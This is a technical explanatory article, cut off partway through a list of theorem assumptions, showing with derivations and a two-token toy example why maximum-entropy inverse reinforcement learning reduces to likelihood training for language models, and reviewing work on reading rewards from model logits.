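# Why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning reduces to likelihood training for language models

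## Text generation as a decision process, and learning rewards from examples

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward from examples of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a number that scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse problem arises when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score, as with walking and driving (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

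Language models also learn from examples. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Basic training adjusts the network to make the example texts as probable as possible, without using a reward. Because adding a token to a text has exactly one result, the longer text, the main maximum-entropy versions of inverse reinforcement learning have the same solutions on text as ordinary training, provided the reward may take any value for each pair of text-so-far and next token.

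### Text as a sequence of choices

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choices. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define one for language models. The state s is the prompt together with all the tokens generated so far, and the action a is the next token. The next state is always the current state with that token appended. A special token marks the end of the text, after which the process stays in a final state and earns no further reward. The policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state, is the language model. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions from the prompt to the finished text. A reward r(s, a) scores the choice of token a after text s, and a trajectory earns the sum of these scores. We call this setup the token decision process.

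Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below one, partly to keep infinite sums finite. Text generation doesn't need discounting. Han and Hu assume that generation stops with probability one, which a maximum response length enforces in practice. Without discounting, a reward at the hundredth token counts as much as a reward at the first. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Hista and Numca* (2026) use the same deterministic, undiscounted process, so the set-up is standard.

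Authors differ more over where to place the reward. Han and Hu place all of it on the final token, as a score for the complete answer. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give every token a reward, and note that this loses no generality because a score for the whole text can always be assigned to the last token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, contrast treating the entire response as a single action with treating each token as an action. The token-level view is needed here because a language model produces its probabilities one token at a time.

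Every action adds a token to the text, so no state recurs, and two different sequences of tokens cannot lead from a prompt to the same state. The states therefore form a tree, and a finished text determines the trajectory that produced it.

In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a trajectory as a product that includes, at each step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state given that action. The second factor matters for a robot whose wheels slip, because the same action can lead to different states. In text generation, it equals one at every step because the sampled token determines the next state. The only randomness outside the policy is in the choice of prompt, so when a model answers the same prompt differently on two occasions, the difference comes from sampling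 the policy.

In a small example of these definitions, the vocabulary has two tokens, `a` and `b`, written in typewriter font to distinguish them from the a that stands for any action. The prompt is empty and every text stops after two tokens, so there are three states in which to choose a token: the empty text, `a` and `b`. The eight demonstrations (example texts to learn from) are `aa` four times, `ab` twice, `ba` once and `bb` once.

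### The likelihood objective

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text y = y₁ … yₙ after a prompt x is a product of next-token probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Likelihood training picks the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the objective becomes

maximise Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

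with one term for every token of every demonstration. Each term conditions on the demonstration's own earlier tokens, never on tokens the model generated. Practitioners know this as teacher forcing, and as Blondel and colleagues remark, it follows from the objective itself. It also makes training cheap. Sampling a text has to go token by token, whereas one pass through the network scores all the tokens of a given text, as Han and Hu note. When the starting point is a model that has already learned from a large body of text, the same procedure goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning.

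In the toy case, suppose the model can set its probabilities in each state independently. The sum then splits into one problem per state, and the best probabilities are the observed frequencies of the next token in that state. Six of the eight texts begin with `a`, so the first token is `a` with probability 3/4. Four of those six continue with `a`, which gives 2/3. Of the two texts that begin with `b`, one continues with `a`, which gives 1/2. Multiplying along each branch gives `aa` 1/2, `ab` 1/4, `ba` 1/8 and `bb` 1/8, the same proportions as in the data. The total log-likelihood is −9.70, compared with −11.09 for a policy that gives both tokens equal probability in every state.

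The assumption about separate states is an idealisation. Blondel and colleagues call it working in function space, which means assuming that the model can represent any function of its inputs exactly, as if it stored a table with an entry for every pair of state and token. A real network shares its parameters across all states, so adjusting a probability in one state also changes probabilities in others.

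### What inverse reinforcement learning asks

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide learning from demonstrations into two branches. Behavioural cloning copies the behaviour directly, and includes likelihood training on text. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the hidden objective behind the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a copied policy describes what an agent does in its present surroundings, but predicting what it would do under changed conditions requires knowing the reward it actually faces.

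Observed behaviour does not determine a unique reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this as a key issue and called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every demonstration optimal.

Less extreme cases are just as hard to rule out. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds to each reward the change in some function of the state from the current state to the next. In the toy case, adding 5 to the reward for opening with `a` and subtracting 5 from the reward for whichever token follows it leaves the total reward of every finished text unchanged. Other changes do alter the best behaviour but, as Gleave and Toyer note, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited.

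The toy case shows a second difficulty. The demonstrators wrote all four possible texts, so if they were strictly maximising reward, all four must tie for the highest total. A reward that makes them tie cannot explain why `aa` appeared four times as often as `bb`, so strict optimality is too rigid a model for demonstrators whose choices vary.

### The maximum-entropy principle

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed an influential solution in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they modeled how taxi drivers choose routes. Their data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumed a reward that gives each count a fixed weight. They then required the model's routes to have the same average counts as the drivers' routes.

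Many probability distributions over routes meet that requirement. To choose among them, Ziebart and colleagues used the maximum-entropy principle, which they credit to Jaynes (1957). It selects the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the data. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so the chosen distribution favours no route beyond what the averages require. Gleave and Toyer explain another reason for this choice, which is that it gives the smallest expected logarithmic loss if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data.

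Suppose we count only the number of `a`s in each toy text. The demonstrations average 11/8 per text. A distribution that puts probability 11/16 on `aa` and 5/16 on `bb` has the same average, but it gives mixed texts zero probability, which the average does not require. The highest-entropy distribution with this average makes each token an `a` with probability 11/16, independently of the other token. It corresponds to a reward of log(11/5), about 0.79, for each `a`.

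| Text | Demonstrations | Likelihood solution | Highest entropy, matching only the average number of `a`s |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aa` | 4 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| `ab` | 2 | 0.250 | 0.215 |
| `ba` | 1 | 0.125 | 0.215 |
| `bb` | 1 | 0.125 | 0.098 |

The last column has the same value for `ab` and `ba` because both texts contain one `a`, even though the demonstrators wrote `ab` twice as often. The two columns differ because the reward here has only one adjustable number. The taxi model had 22 weights (and a small fixed penalty per road segment) for a road network with over 900,000 possible actions. A reward with a separate value for each pair of text-so-far and next token is far less restricted.

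### Soft value and the soft-optimal policy

The same idea can be applied to each choice separately. The soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus a bonus for entropy in its choices. The temperature sets the size of the bonus and equals one unless stated otherwise. This policy gives better actions higher probability but never gives worse ones zero probability. Suboptimal demonstrations are therefore unlikely under the model, whereas strict optimality would make them impossible.

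To find the policy, let Q(s, a) be the best reward plus entropy obtainable by choosing token a in state s and acting well afterwards. In a single state, the task is to choose probabilities p(a) that maximise Σ p(a) [Q(s, a) − log p(a)] and sum to one. Setting the derivatives to zero makes p(a) proportional to exp Q(s, a). Substituting this back gives the maximum itself, the soft value of the state:

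V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

In the token decision process, Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus the soft value of the lengthened text, which is zero once the text is finished. Because texts have a maximum length and states never recur, a single backward pass from the last token computes every value, and the solution exists and is unique without a discount. Blondel and colleagues contrast this with the general case, where the standard guarantee requires a discount factor below one and finding the solution usually requires repeated approximation.

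If the reward is log 3 for writing `a` after `a` and zero for everything else, the soft value is log(3 + 1) = log 4 after `a` and log(1 + 1) = log 2 after `b`. At the empty text it is log(4 + 2) = log 6, so the policy opens with `a` with probability 4/6. The opening token earns no reward, but `a` is more likely because its soft value includes the reward available from the text that can follow it.

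The entropy bonus also rules out the zero reward. In the toy case, a reward of zero everywhere now predicts that all four texts are equally likely, which is not the best fit to the demonstrations. The maximum-entropy principle selects one distribution over behaviour, but many rewards still produce it. Cao and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy with positive probabilities, and any function chosen as the value function, exactly one reward yields both. In the toy case, a reward consists of six numbers, two for each of three states. The policy sets one probability per state, which removes three degrees of freedom and leaves three. This remaining freedom is potential shaping, with a function that is zero at finished texts.

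### Models that score whole texts

The soft value at the start of the example is the logarithm of 3 + 1 + 1 + 1, with one term for each finished text. An energy-based model is defined by the same kind of sum over complete texts. It gives each whole sequence a score R(x, y) and sets its probability to exp R(x, y) divided by the sum of exp R over all possible sequences. (The energy is the score with its sign reversed.) An ordinary language model normalises over the vocabulary at each step, which is easy, but an energy-based model normalises over all texts at once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 20 tokens, that sum has about 10⁹⁴ terms. Blondel and colleagues note that if the score is the total reward of a text, fitting an energy-based model to demonstrations is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

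### Three readings

This result, called the equivalence from here on, can be interpreted in at least three ways for a language model. On the first reading, likelihood training has taught the model a reward, and the equivalence shows how to recover it from the model's probabilities. On the second, the equivalence is empty, because any policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward, so calling the model soft-optimal adds no information about it. On the third, likelihood training is the limiting case of inverse reinforcement learning in which the reward is unrestricted, so the two methods can differ again once the reward is restricted.

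## Why the two forms of inverse reinforcement learning become likelihood training

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has two main forms, which differ in the entropy they maximise. Trajectory-level IRL, from 2008, uses the entropy of whole trajectories. Causal-entropy IRL, from 2010, counts only the entropy of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. On text, the two entropies are equal apart from a constant for the choice of prompt. With an unrestricted reward, both forms then have the same solutions as likelihood training. The proof requires little beyond the soft-value equations above.

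### Trajectory-level IRL

In their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues chose the highest-entropy distribution over routes that matched the drivers' average counts. Let f(τ) be the list of counts for a trajectory τ, and f̃ its average over the demonstrations. The problem is to

maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ p(τ) = 1

The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Here that means one weight for each count, collected in a list θ, and one more number for the condition that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each p(τ) to zero gives log p(τ) = θ·f(τ) + constant, and therefore

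p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all trajectories.

This calculation also produces the reward. The weights θ were introduced as multipliers that enforce the match with the data, but θ·f(τ) acts as a total reward R(τ). Trajectories with equal total reward are equally likely, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is e (about 2.72) times as likely.

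The weights that match the demonstrations' average feature counts, f̃, also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations within this family of distributions. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). Its derivative with respect to θ is f̃ minus the model's average feature counts, which is zero exactly when the two agree. Trajectory-level IRL is therefore already a form of likelihood fitting. It differs from ordinary language-model training in that it normalises over complete trajectories and its reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features.

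The formula for p(τ) assumes that each action has one result. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues imagined drawing every possible random outcome in advance. Any single draw makes the process deterministic, so the formula applies to it, and the true distribution is an average over draws. Because that average is generally intractable, they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every draw. This gives

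p(τ) ≈ (exp R(τ) / Z) · Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where P is the environment's probability of the next state. The approximation can make risky actions look attractive. In text generation every factor P equals one, so the original formula is exact.

### Causal-entropy IRL

An agent in a random environment chooses each action before it learns which state will follow. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, built this fact into the objective. They maximised the causal entropy

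H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁ … Sₜ, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁)

in which each term measures the uncertainty about one action given the states and actions so far. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition each action on the complete sequence of states, including later ones.

The distinction matters a great deal for text because every later state contains the earlier tokens. In the toy case, the likelihood solution has a causal entropy of 1.213 (using natural logarithms), with 0.562 from the first token and 0.651 from the second. If the second state is `a`, the first token must have been `a`, so conditioning on all the states would reduce the first token's contribution to zero.

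Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey maximised causal entropy subject to the same matching of average counts, taking the transition probabilities as given. The solution is the soft-optimal policy for a reward r built from the multipliers. V and π follow from Q as before, but Q now averages over the possible next states s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In the token decision process the sum has only one term. Replacing the log-sum-exp in V with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the classic algorithm for finding a strictly optimal policy.

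The 2010 paper also extends the adversarial argument for maximum entropy to this setting. When a predictor sees each state only as it occurs, the causal-entropy solution has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss. According to Ziebart and colleagues, maximising other entropies and averaging over future states doesn't give this guarantee. They tested the method on a task where the choice between the two forms matters in practice, learning to hover a simulated helicopter with random dynamics from five imperfect demonstrations of 100 steps each.

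### How the entropy of a trajectory splits

A trajectory's probability is a product of policy and environment factors, so its logarithm is a sum. Averaging that sum and reversing its sign gives

trajectory entropy = H(S₁) + Σ H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ) + Σ H(Aₜ | Sₜ)

Gleave and Toyer call the middle sum the state transition entropy. The last sum is the causal entropy, because in a Markov decision process the current state contains all the relevant information about the past. H(S₁) is the entropy of the prompt, which the policy can't influence.

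If the toy texts were typed on a keyboard whose `a` key printed `b` one time in ten and whose `b` key always worked, each press of `a` would add 0.325 to the middle sum, the transition entropy. A method that maximises trajectory entropy would then favour the `a` key just because its result is uncertain. Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy for random environments because it removes this bias.

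With a working keyboard, the text so far and the chosen token determine the next state, so H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ) is zero at every step. Trajectory entropy and causal entropy then differ only by the constant H(S₁), so the two forms of IRL are the same problem. The toy case has only one prompt, so H(S₁) is also zero. The entropy over complete texts is ½ log 2 + ¼ log 4 + ⅛ log 8 + ⅛ log 8 = 1.213, which matches the causal entropy summed over the two tokens.

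### From single tokens to whole texts

Gleave and Toyer also prove the agreement directly. Their Lemma 3.4 starts from the soft-optimal policy, which makes its choices one at a time, and arrives at the 2008 formula for whole trajectories. For a text y = y₁ … yₙ that passes through states s₁ … sₙ and finishes in sₙ₊₁, the steps are

log p(y) = Σ [Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ)]

= Σ [r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

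= R(y) + V(sₙ₊₁) − V(s₁)

The first line is the definition of the policy. The second replaces Q with reward plus next soft value, which is legitimate because there is only one possible next state. In the third line the sum telescopes: each intermediate soft value occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the values at the two ends. A finished text has soft value zero, so

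p(y) = exp(R(y)) / Z, with log Z = V(start)

where the start is the prompt. Since the probabilities of all finished texts sum to one, Z must be the sum of exp R over those texts. This is the energy-based model described earlier, with the total reward as its score.

We can think of exp R(y) as the weight of a finished text y. The exponential of a partial text's soft value is then the total weight of its possible completions, counting only rewards still to come. The probability of a next token is the share of that total from completions that begin with that token.

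In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues criticised models that normalise separately at each state, as language models do. In their example, three routes with equal reward lead from A to B. One starts on its own road, and the other two share a road before splitting. A per-state model weighs each opening road by the best route available after it, so it gives the two roads equal probability. The lone route therefore gets probability 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. Trajectory-level IRL gives each route 1/3 because their rewards are equal. It also predicted routes better on the taxi data, where its most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the per-state model.

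Normalising at each state can still give each route its correct probability of 1/3 if the scores include soft values. The soft value of the shared road is log 2, because two routes follow it, and that of the lone road is log 1. A softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by their sum, turns these values into probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The two routes on the shared road split its 2/3 equally, so all three routes get 1/3. A model that normalises token by token can therefore represent a distribution over whole texts exactly, provided its scores include the soft value of what may follow.

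### The gradient of the likelihood

From here on the reward may be any function r with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network. Lemma 3.4 gives the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations for a prompt as the average of R(y) minus V(start). Because V(start) is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, its derivative is a weighted average of the derivatives of R, with the model's own probabilities as weights. The gradient is therefore

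average of ∇R over the demonstrations − average of ∇R over the model's own texts

An update raises the reward of what the demonstrators wrote and lowers the reward of what the model currently writes. With the 2008 reward, ∇R is the list of counts, so the formula reduces to the difference in average counts found above.

The second average takes the most computation. It covers every text the model could produce under the current reward, and estimating it by sampling requires the soft-optimal policy for that reward. Each update changes the reward, so the policy must be recomputed too. Gleave and Toyer describe this as extremely computationally demanding in large environments. An alternative is to sample directly from the energy-based model, but Blondel and colleagues explain that this typically takes long chains of small random edits. In practice nobody runs these chains to convergence, so the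 samples are only approximate.

### Replacing rewards with logits

A language model already outputs a number for each possible next token, called a logit, and applies a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. If q(s, y) is the logit of token y after text s, then

π(y|s) = exp(q(s, y) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σⱼ exp q(s, j)

where j runs over the vocabulary. These are the equations of the soft-optimal policy with q in place of Q. Instead of adjusting a reward and then solving for Q, one can adjust Q itself. The log-likelihood of a text becomes

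log p(y) = Σ [q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ)]

which is the next-token objective of likelihood training. It has the same value as R(y) − V(start), but the normalising term has changed shape. The single sum over all texts has split into one softmax per token, each of which sums over the vocabulary at a state that the demonstration passes through. The next token in the demonstration contributes 1 − π(yₜ|sₜ) to the gradient for its own logit, and every other token j contributes −π(j|sₜ).

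Training still compares the demonstrations with the model, but only on the next token. We can therefore compute the model's side of the comparison exactly, without sampling texts from the model, by adding up one term for each token in the vocabulary.

The gradients with respect to rewards and logits differ, even when the starting policy is the same. In the toy case, setting every reward or every logit to zero makes all four texts equally likely. The table shows the first gradient for rewards and for logits, averaged over the eight demonstrations.

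| Text so far, next token | Share of demonstrations | Gradient for the reward | Gradient for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, `a` | 3/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| empty, `b` | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| `a`, `a` | 1/2 | +1/4 | +1/8 |
| `a`, `b` | 1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
| `b`, `a` | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| `b`, `b` | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |

The last two rows show how the two methods can pass through different policies during training, even though they end at the same one. Half of the model's texts begin with `b`, but only a quarter of the demonstrations do. Lowering the rewards available after `b` helps to correct this, because it lowers the soft value of `b` and so makes `b` less likely as the opening token. Lowering both logits after `b` would change nothing, because a logit affects only the choice at its own state, and that choice already has the right probabilities.

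### The map between rewards and logits

Blondel and colleagues, whose paper reached its fourth version in May 2026, wrote down the exact conversion. Let s+y denote text s with token y appended. A reward becomes a logit when one adds the soft value of the longer text:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s+y)

For a token that ends the text there is nothing to add, so q = r. The inverse subtracts the same quantity:

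r(s, y) = q(s, y) − V(s+y)

In function space, reward functions and sets of logits correspond one to one. Blondel and colleagues derive this from the chain rule of probability alone. They start with a distribution over complete texts and sum the probabilities of all texts that share a beginning to get the probability of that beginning. They then divide the probability of each beginning by that of the beginning one token shorter, which gives the next-token probabilities. Applying these steps to exp R(y)/Z gives the soft-value equations without requiring any reinforcement-learning terms.

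Different rewards can produce the same model behaviour, even though rewards and logits match one to one. Adding a constant c(s) to every logit at state s leaves the softmax unchanged, but under the inverse map it changes the reward by c(s) − c(s+y). This is potential shaping with −c as the potential function, so behaviour leaves the reward undetermined by exactly these constants.

Their proposition about training follows directly from the map. For any distribution over prompts and responses, the best achievable likelihood of the data is the same whether we optimise the logits of the token-by-token model or the rewards of the energy-based model. A reward function is optimal exactly when the logits it maps to are optimal.

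A whole text's score can be assigned to its last token, so the proof can use token rewards without losing generality. The map pairs each reward function with logits that give each text the same probability as the reward function does, and every possible set of logits corresponds to a reward function. Both problems therefore cover the same distributions and use the same likelihood, so they have the same optimum. Both losses are also convex in function space, so any local minimum there is also global. The proof does not cover networks of limited size, for which Blondel and colleagues provide an error bound and small experiments.

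Some demonstrations have no finite optimal reward because they leave out some texts. If nobody in the toy case had written `bb`, the likelihood would keep rising as the reward for `b` after `b` fell towards minus infinity. The logit for `b` after `b` would also fall without limit. Real training data omit nearly all possible texts, so in function space, likelihood training and IRL both approach a model that gives zero probability to any text outside the data.

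The two directions of the map require very different amounts of computation. Suppose the vocabulary has K tokens and texts have at most T tokens. Reading the rewards along a given text from the logits requires a log-sum-exp over K logits at each of about T states, or roughly K × T operations. The computations at different states are independent, so they can run in parallel. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text length of 20, the total is about a million operations.

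Computing logits from rewards is much harder. The logit of the first token depends on the soft value of the next state, which depends on the soft values of all the states after it, to the end of every possible text. The computation grows as K to the power T, which is about 10⁹⁴ in the same example.

A backward pass over the Pittsburgh road network was feasible because many routes lead through the same intersection and can share one soft value there. The state of a language model is the whole text so far, so two different texts never reach the same state, and each needs its own soft value. The tree structure that makes the token decision process easy to analyse therefore prevents this sharing. If the state were only the most recent token, many texts would share a state, and the computation would fall to about T × K², or 5 × 10¹⁰, operations.

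Likelihood training fits the logits directly, without first writing down a reward, so it avoids the heavy computation needed to get a policy from a reward. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and needs the corresponding policy, so practical algorithms have to approximate that computation.

### Two rewards for the same demonstrations

The toy case illustrates the map. One reward that explains the eight demonstrations is zero for the first token and, for the final token, the logarithm of the number of times the whole text occurred: log 4 for `aa`, log 2 for `ab`, and log 1 = 0 for both `ba` and `bb`.

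We calculate the soft values backwards from the last token. The soft value is log(4 + 2) = log 6 after `a` and log(1 + 1) = log 2 after `b`. The first token has no reward, so these values are also its two logits. The soft value at the start is then log(6 + 2) = log 8. The policy generates `a` as the first token with probability 6/8, and as the second token with probability 4/6 after `a` and 1/2 after `b`.

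Without the soft values, the first token's logits would be just its rewards. Both rewards are zero, so the policy would start with `a` only half the time.

Another explanation is the log-probability reward, which assigns each token the logarithm of its probability under the likelihood solution, such as log 3/4 for opening with `a`. The soft value of every state is then the logarithm of a sum of probabilities, which is log 1 = 0, so each logit equals its reward.

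| | Reward on the final token | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| First token: `a`, `b` | 0, 0 | log 3/4, log 1/4 |
| After `a`: `a`, `b` | log 4, log 2 | log 2/3, log 1/3 |
| After `b`: `a`, `b` | 0, 0 | log 1/2, log 1/2 |
| Soft value after `a`, after `b` | log 6, log 2 | 0, 0 |
| Soft value at the start | log 8 | 0 |
| Probability of `aa`, `ab`, `ba`, `bb` | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 |
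| Total log-likelihood | −9.704 | −9.704 |

By Lemma 3.4, the log-likelihood in the first column is 4 log 4 + 2 log 2 − 8 log 8. In the second column the normaliser is zero, so the log-likelihood is the sum of the demonstrations' rewards, 4 log ½ + 2 log ¼ + 2 log ⅛. Both equal −9.704, the same value that counting next-token frequencies gave earlier.

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with the soft value in the first column as the potential. For example, the reward for opening with `a` becomes 0 + log 6 − log 8 = log(3/4). The same calculation turns any reward with this soft-optimal policy into the log-probability reward, because the policy is defined by log π(y|s) = r(s, y) + V(s+y) − V(s).

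### What each assumption contributes

The derivation used three assumptions: a token has a single result, that result is known, and the reward is unrestricted. Each has a different role in the derivation, and outside text generation one can hold without the others.

In a deterministic environment, the two entropies agree, so the two forms of IRL do too. Determinism also makes the likelihood formula exact for a finite set of demonstrations. In a random environment, Q contains the *average* soft value of the possible next states, while a demonstration shows only the state that occurred. Gleave and Toyer cancel the average against the soft value of the observed state by assuming that the demonstrations follow the true transition probabilities, but they point out that a finite sample may not. For example, if the faulty `a` key happened to work every time the demonstrators pressed it, no policy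 could reproduce both their key presses and the resulting texts on average. When each token has only one possible result, the average equals the observed value, so the terms cancel in every demonstration.

Knowing the transitions makes it possible to read a reward from the logits. In general the inverse map is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

and someone who doesn't know P can't evaluate the last term. This is a different requirement from determinism. A robot in an unmapped maze may face perfectly predictable corridors, in which case the two forms of IRL agree, but without the map there is no telling which state's soft value to subtract. In a board game with fair dice the reverse holds: the moves are random, yet anyone can work out the average. For a language model the next state is the current text with a token added, so one can run the network on the longer text and compute V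 from the logits it returns.

The log-probability reward doesn't even need this knowledge, because it depends on the policy alone. It also shows what the unrestricted reward contributes. Take any process that ends after a limited number of steps, with transitions as random as one likes, and any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Set r(s, a) = log π(a|s) and work backwards:

1. At the end of the process the soft value is zero.
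2. If the soft value is zero in every possible next state, its average is zero too, whatever the transition probabilities. Hence Q(s, a) = log π(a|s).
3. The soft value of the current state is then log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, and the argument repeats one step earlier.

The soft-optimal policy for this reward is exp(Q − V) = π, the policy we started with. Every policy with positive probabilities is therefore soft-optimal for some reward, which is also the basis for the objection that the equivalence is empty.

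When the reward is unrestricted, fitting a soft-optimal policy in causal-entropy IRL becomes likelihood training on actions. Given the first state, the log-likelihood of a demonstrated trajectory is the sum of log π(aₜ|sₜ) plus the sum of log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and only the first sum depends on the reward. Since an unrestricted reward can produce any policy, the best fit is the policy that gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability in each state. This also holds for the faulty keyboard, provided the demonstrations record which keys people pressed. Trajectory-level IRL gives the same result when transitions are deterministic.

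Even on text, IRL is no longer equivalent to likelihood training when the reward is restricted. With the earlier reward that depends only on the number of `a`s, trajectory-level and causal-entropy IRL still match each other, but their best total log-likelihood is −9.94, below the −9.704 that likelihood training reaches.

The entropy side of the problem gives the same answer. An unrestricted reward has a separate parameter for each pair of text-so-far and next token, so the model must match the frequency of every such pair in the demonstrations. The last pair in a finished text identifies the whole text, so matching these frequencies fixes the probability of every text. Only one distribution satisfies these constraints, so maximizing entropy doesn't change the result.

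## The view that training on text teaches a model a reward

Some researchers conclude from the equivalence that a model trained only to predict text has also learned a reward representing what its demonstrators were aiming at, and that anyone who can see the model's logits can compute this reward without further training. Two papers from 2025 argue this most fully. Their derivations of the equivalence are correct after one small repair. Their further theorems, about how accurate and useful the reward is, need much stronger assumptions than the equivalence does, and one of them doesn't apply to likelihood training.

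### From preferences to demonstrations

The idea first appeared in work on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the response people chose over the one they rejected, relative to a fixed reference model. Rafailov and colleagues proved the one-to-one match between rewards and logits described earlier. They showed that two different rewards can't share the same Q-values by working backwards from the finished texts to the first token choice where the rewards differ. All later rewards are the same, so the next soft values are too, and the Q-values must differ. They concluded that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft Q-values for some reward, but warned that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

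They also looked for signs that the reward is meaningful. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and scored each token by how much more probable it was under the trained model than under the reference model. In one summary, they changed a salary offer from 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The scores dropped on the altered words and changed little elsewhere. This evidence consists of a few examples, and the model had seen rejected summaries as well as preferred ones, whereas likelihood training uses only demonstrations.

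Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ p log(p/q), where p is the demonstrators' distribution over whole responses and q is the model's. Only the term −Σ p log q depends on the model, and it is the expected negative log-likelihood. The divergence is large when the model gives low probability to something the demonstrators often write, so training spreads probability over everything they write. Despite the title, Sun doesn't compute a reward, and argues that alignment should focus more on good responses than on recovering the demonstrators' exact reward.

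### Reading a reward from the logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, went further and computed one. They call it the endogenous reward, because it is already inside the model. They start from inverse reinforcement learning as a contest between a reward r and a policy π:

max over r, min over π: demonstrations' average reward − (π's average reward + α · π's entropy)

Here α is the temperature. The policy scores as high as possible under the current reward, and the reward changes to raise the demonstrators' score relative to the policy's.

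To solve this, they borrow a method from Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, who worked on control tasks such as Atari games. Q-values determine both a soft-optimal policy and a reward, so Garg and colleagues train a single function Q instead of two functions that compete. On text, the derivation has three steps:

1. For any fixed reward, the best competitor is the soft-optimal policy, and its reward plus entropy equals V(start). The objective becomes the demonstrations' average reward minus V(start).
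2. Replace each reward r(s, a) with Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the lengthened text.
3. The soft values telescope, which leaves the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the demonstrated tokens.

Li, Xu and colleagues give these steps in an appendix. In the main text they start from the result of step 3, which they call the inverse reinforcement learning objective, and prove that the logits of a likelihood-trained model maximise it. The proof needs only one line of algebra. Because Q(s, a) − V(s) is α log π(a|s), the objective is already the log-likelihood, and their Proposition 1 amounts to the claim that maximum-likelihood logits maximise the likelihood. They can fairly reply that the appendix begins with a genuine inverse reinforcement learning problem and establishes the connection there.

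Applying the inverse map to the logits then gives the reward:

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Adding this up over a response y to a prompt x gives

R(y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x)

A response therefore scores highly if the model assigns it a high probability, which Li, Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that similar responses were common in the training data. In their view, developers could skip the separate reward model, which usually requires expensive human comparisons, and could change the reward by changing the instructions in the prompt. The formula also covers existing systems that ask a model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as a score, since "Yes" is a response of one token. They also report experiments in which the reward helped pick better responses and improved a mathematics model.

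They accept that potential shaping makes it impossible to recover the true reward, even with perfect knowledge of the demonstrators' policy. But shaping shifts R(y) by the same amount for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change the differences in reward between those responses. Their accuracy theorem is therefore about comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

### How accurate the comparisons are

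Theorem 1 rests on four assumptions:

- Every response has the same length H, with padding after the end if necessary.
- The demonstrators follow the soft-optimal policy π* for an unknown true reward r*, with the same temperature α.
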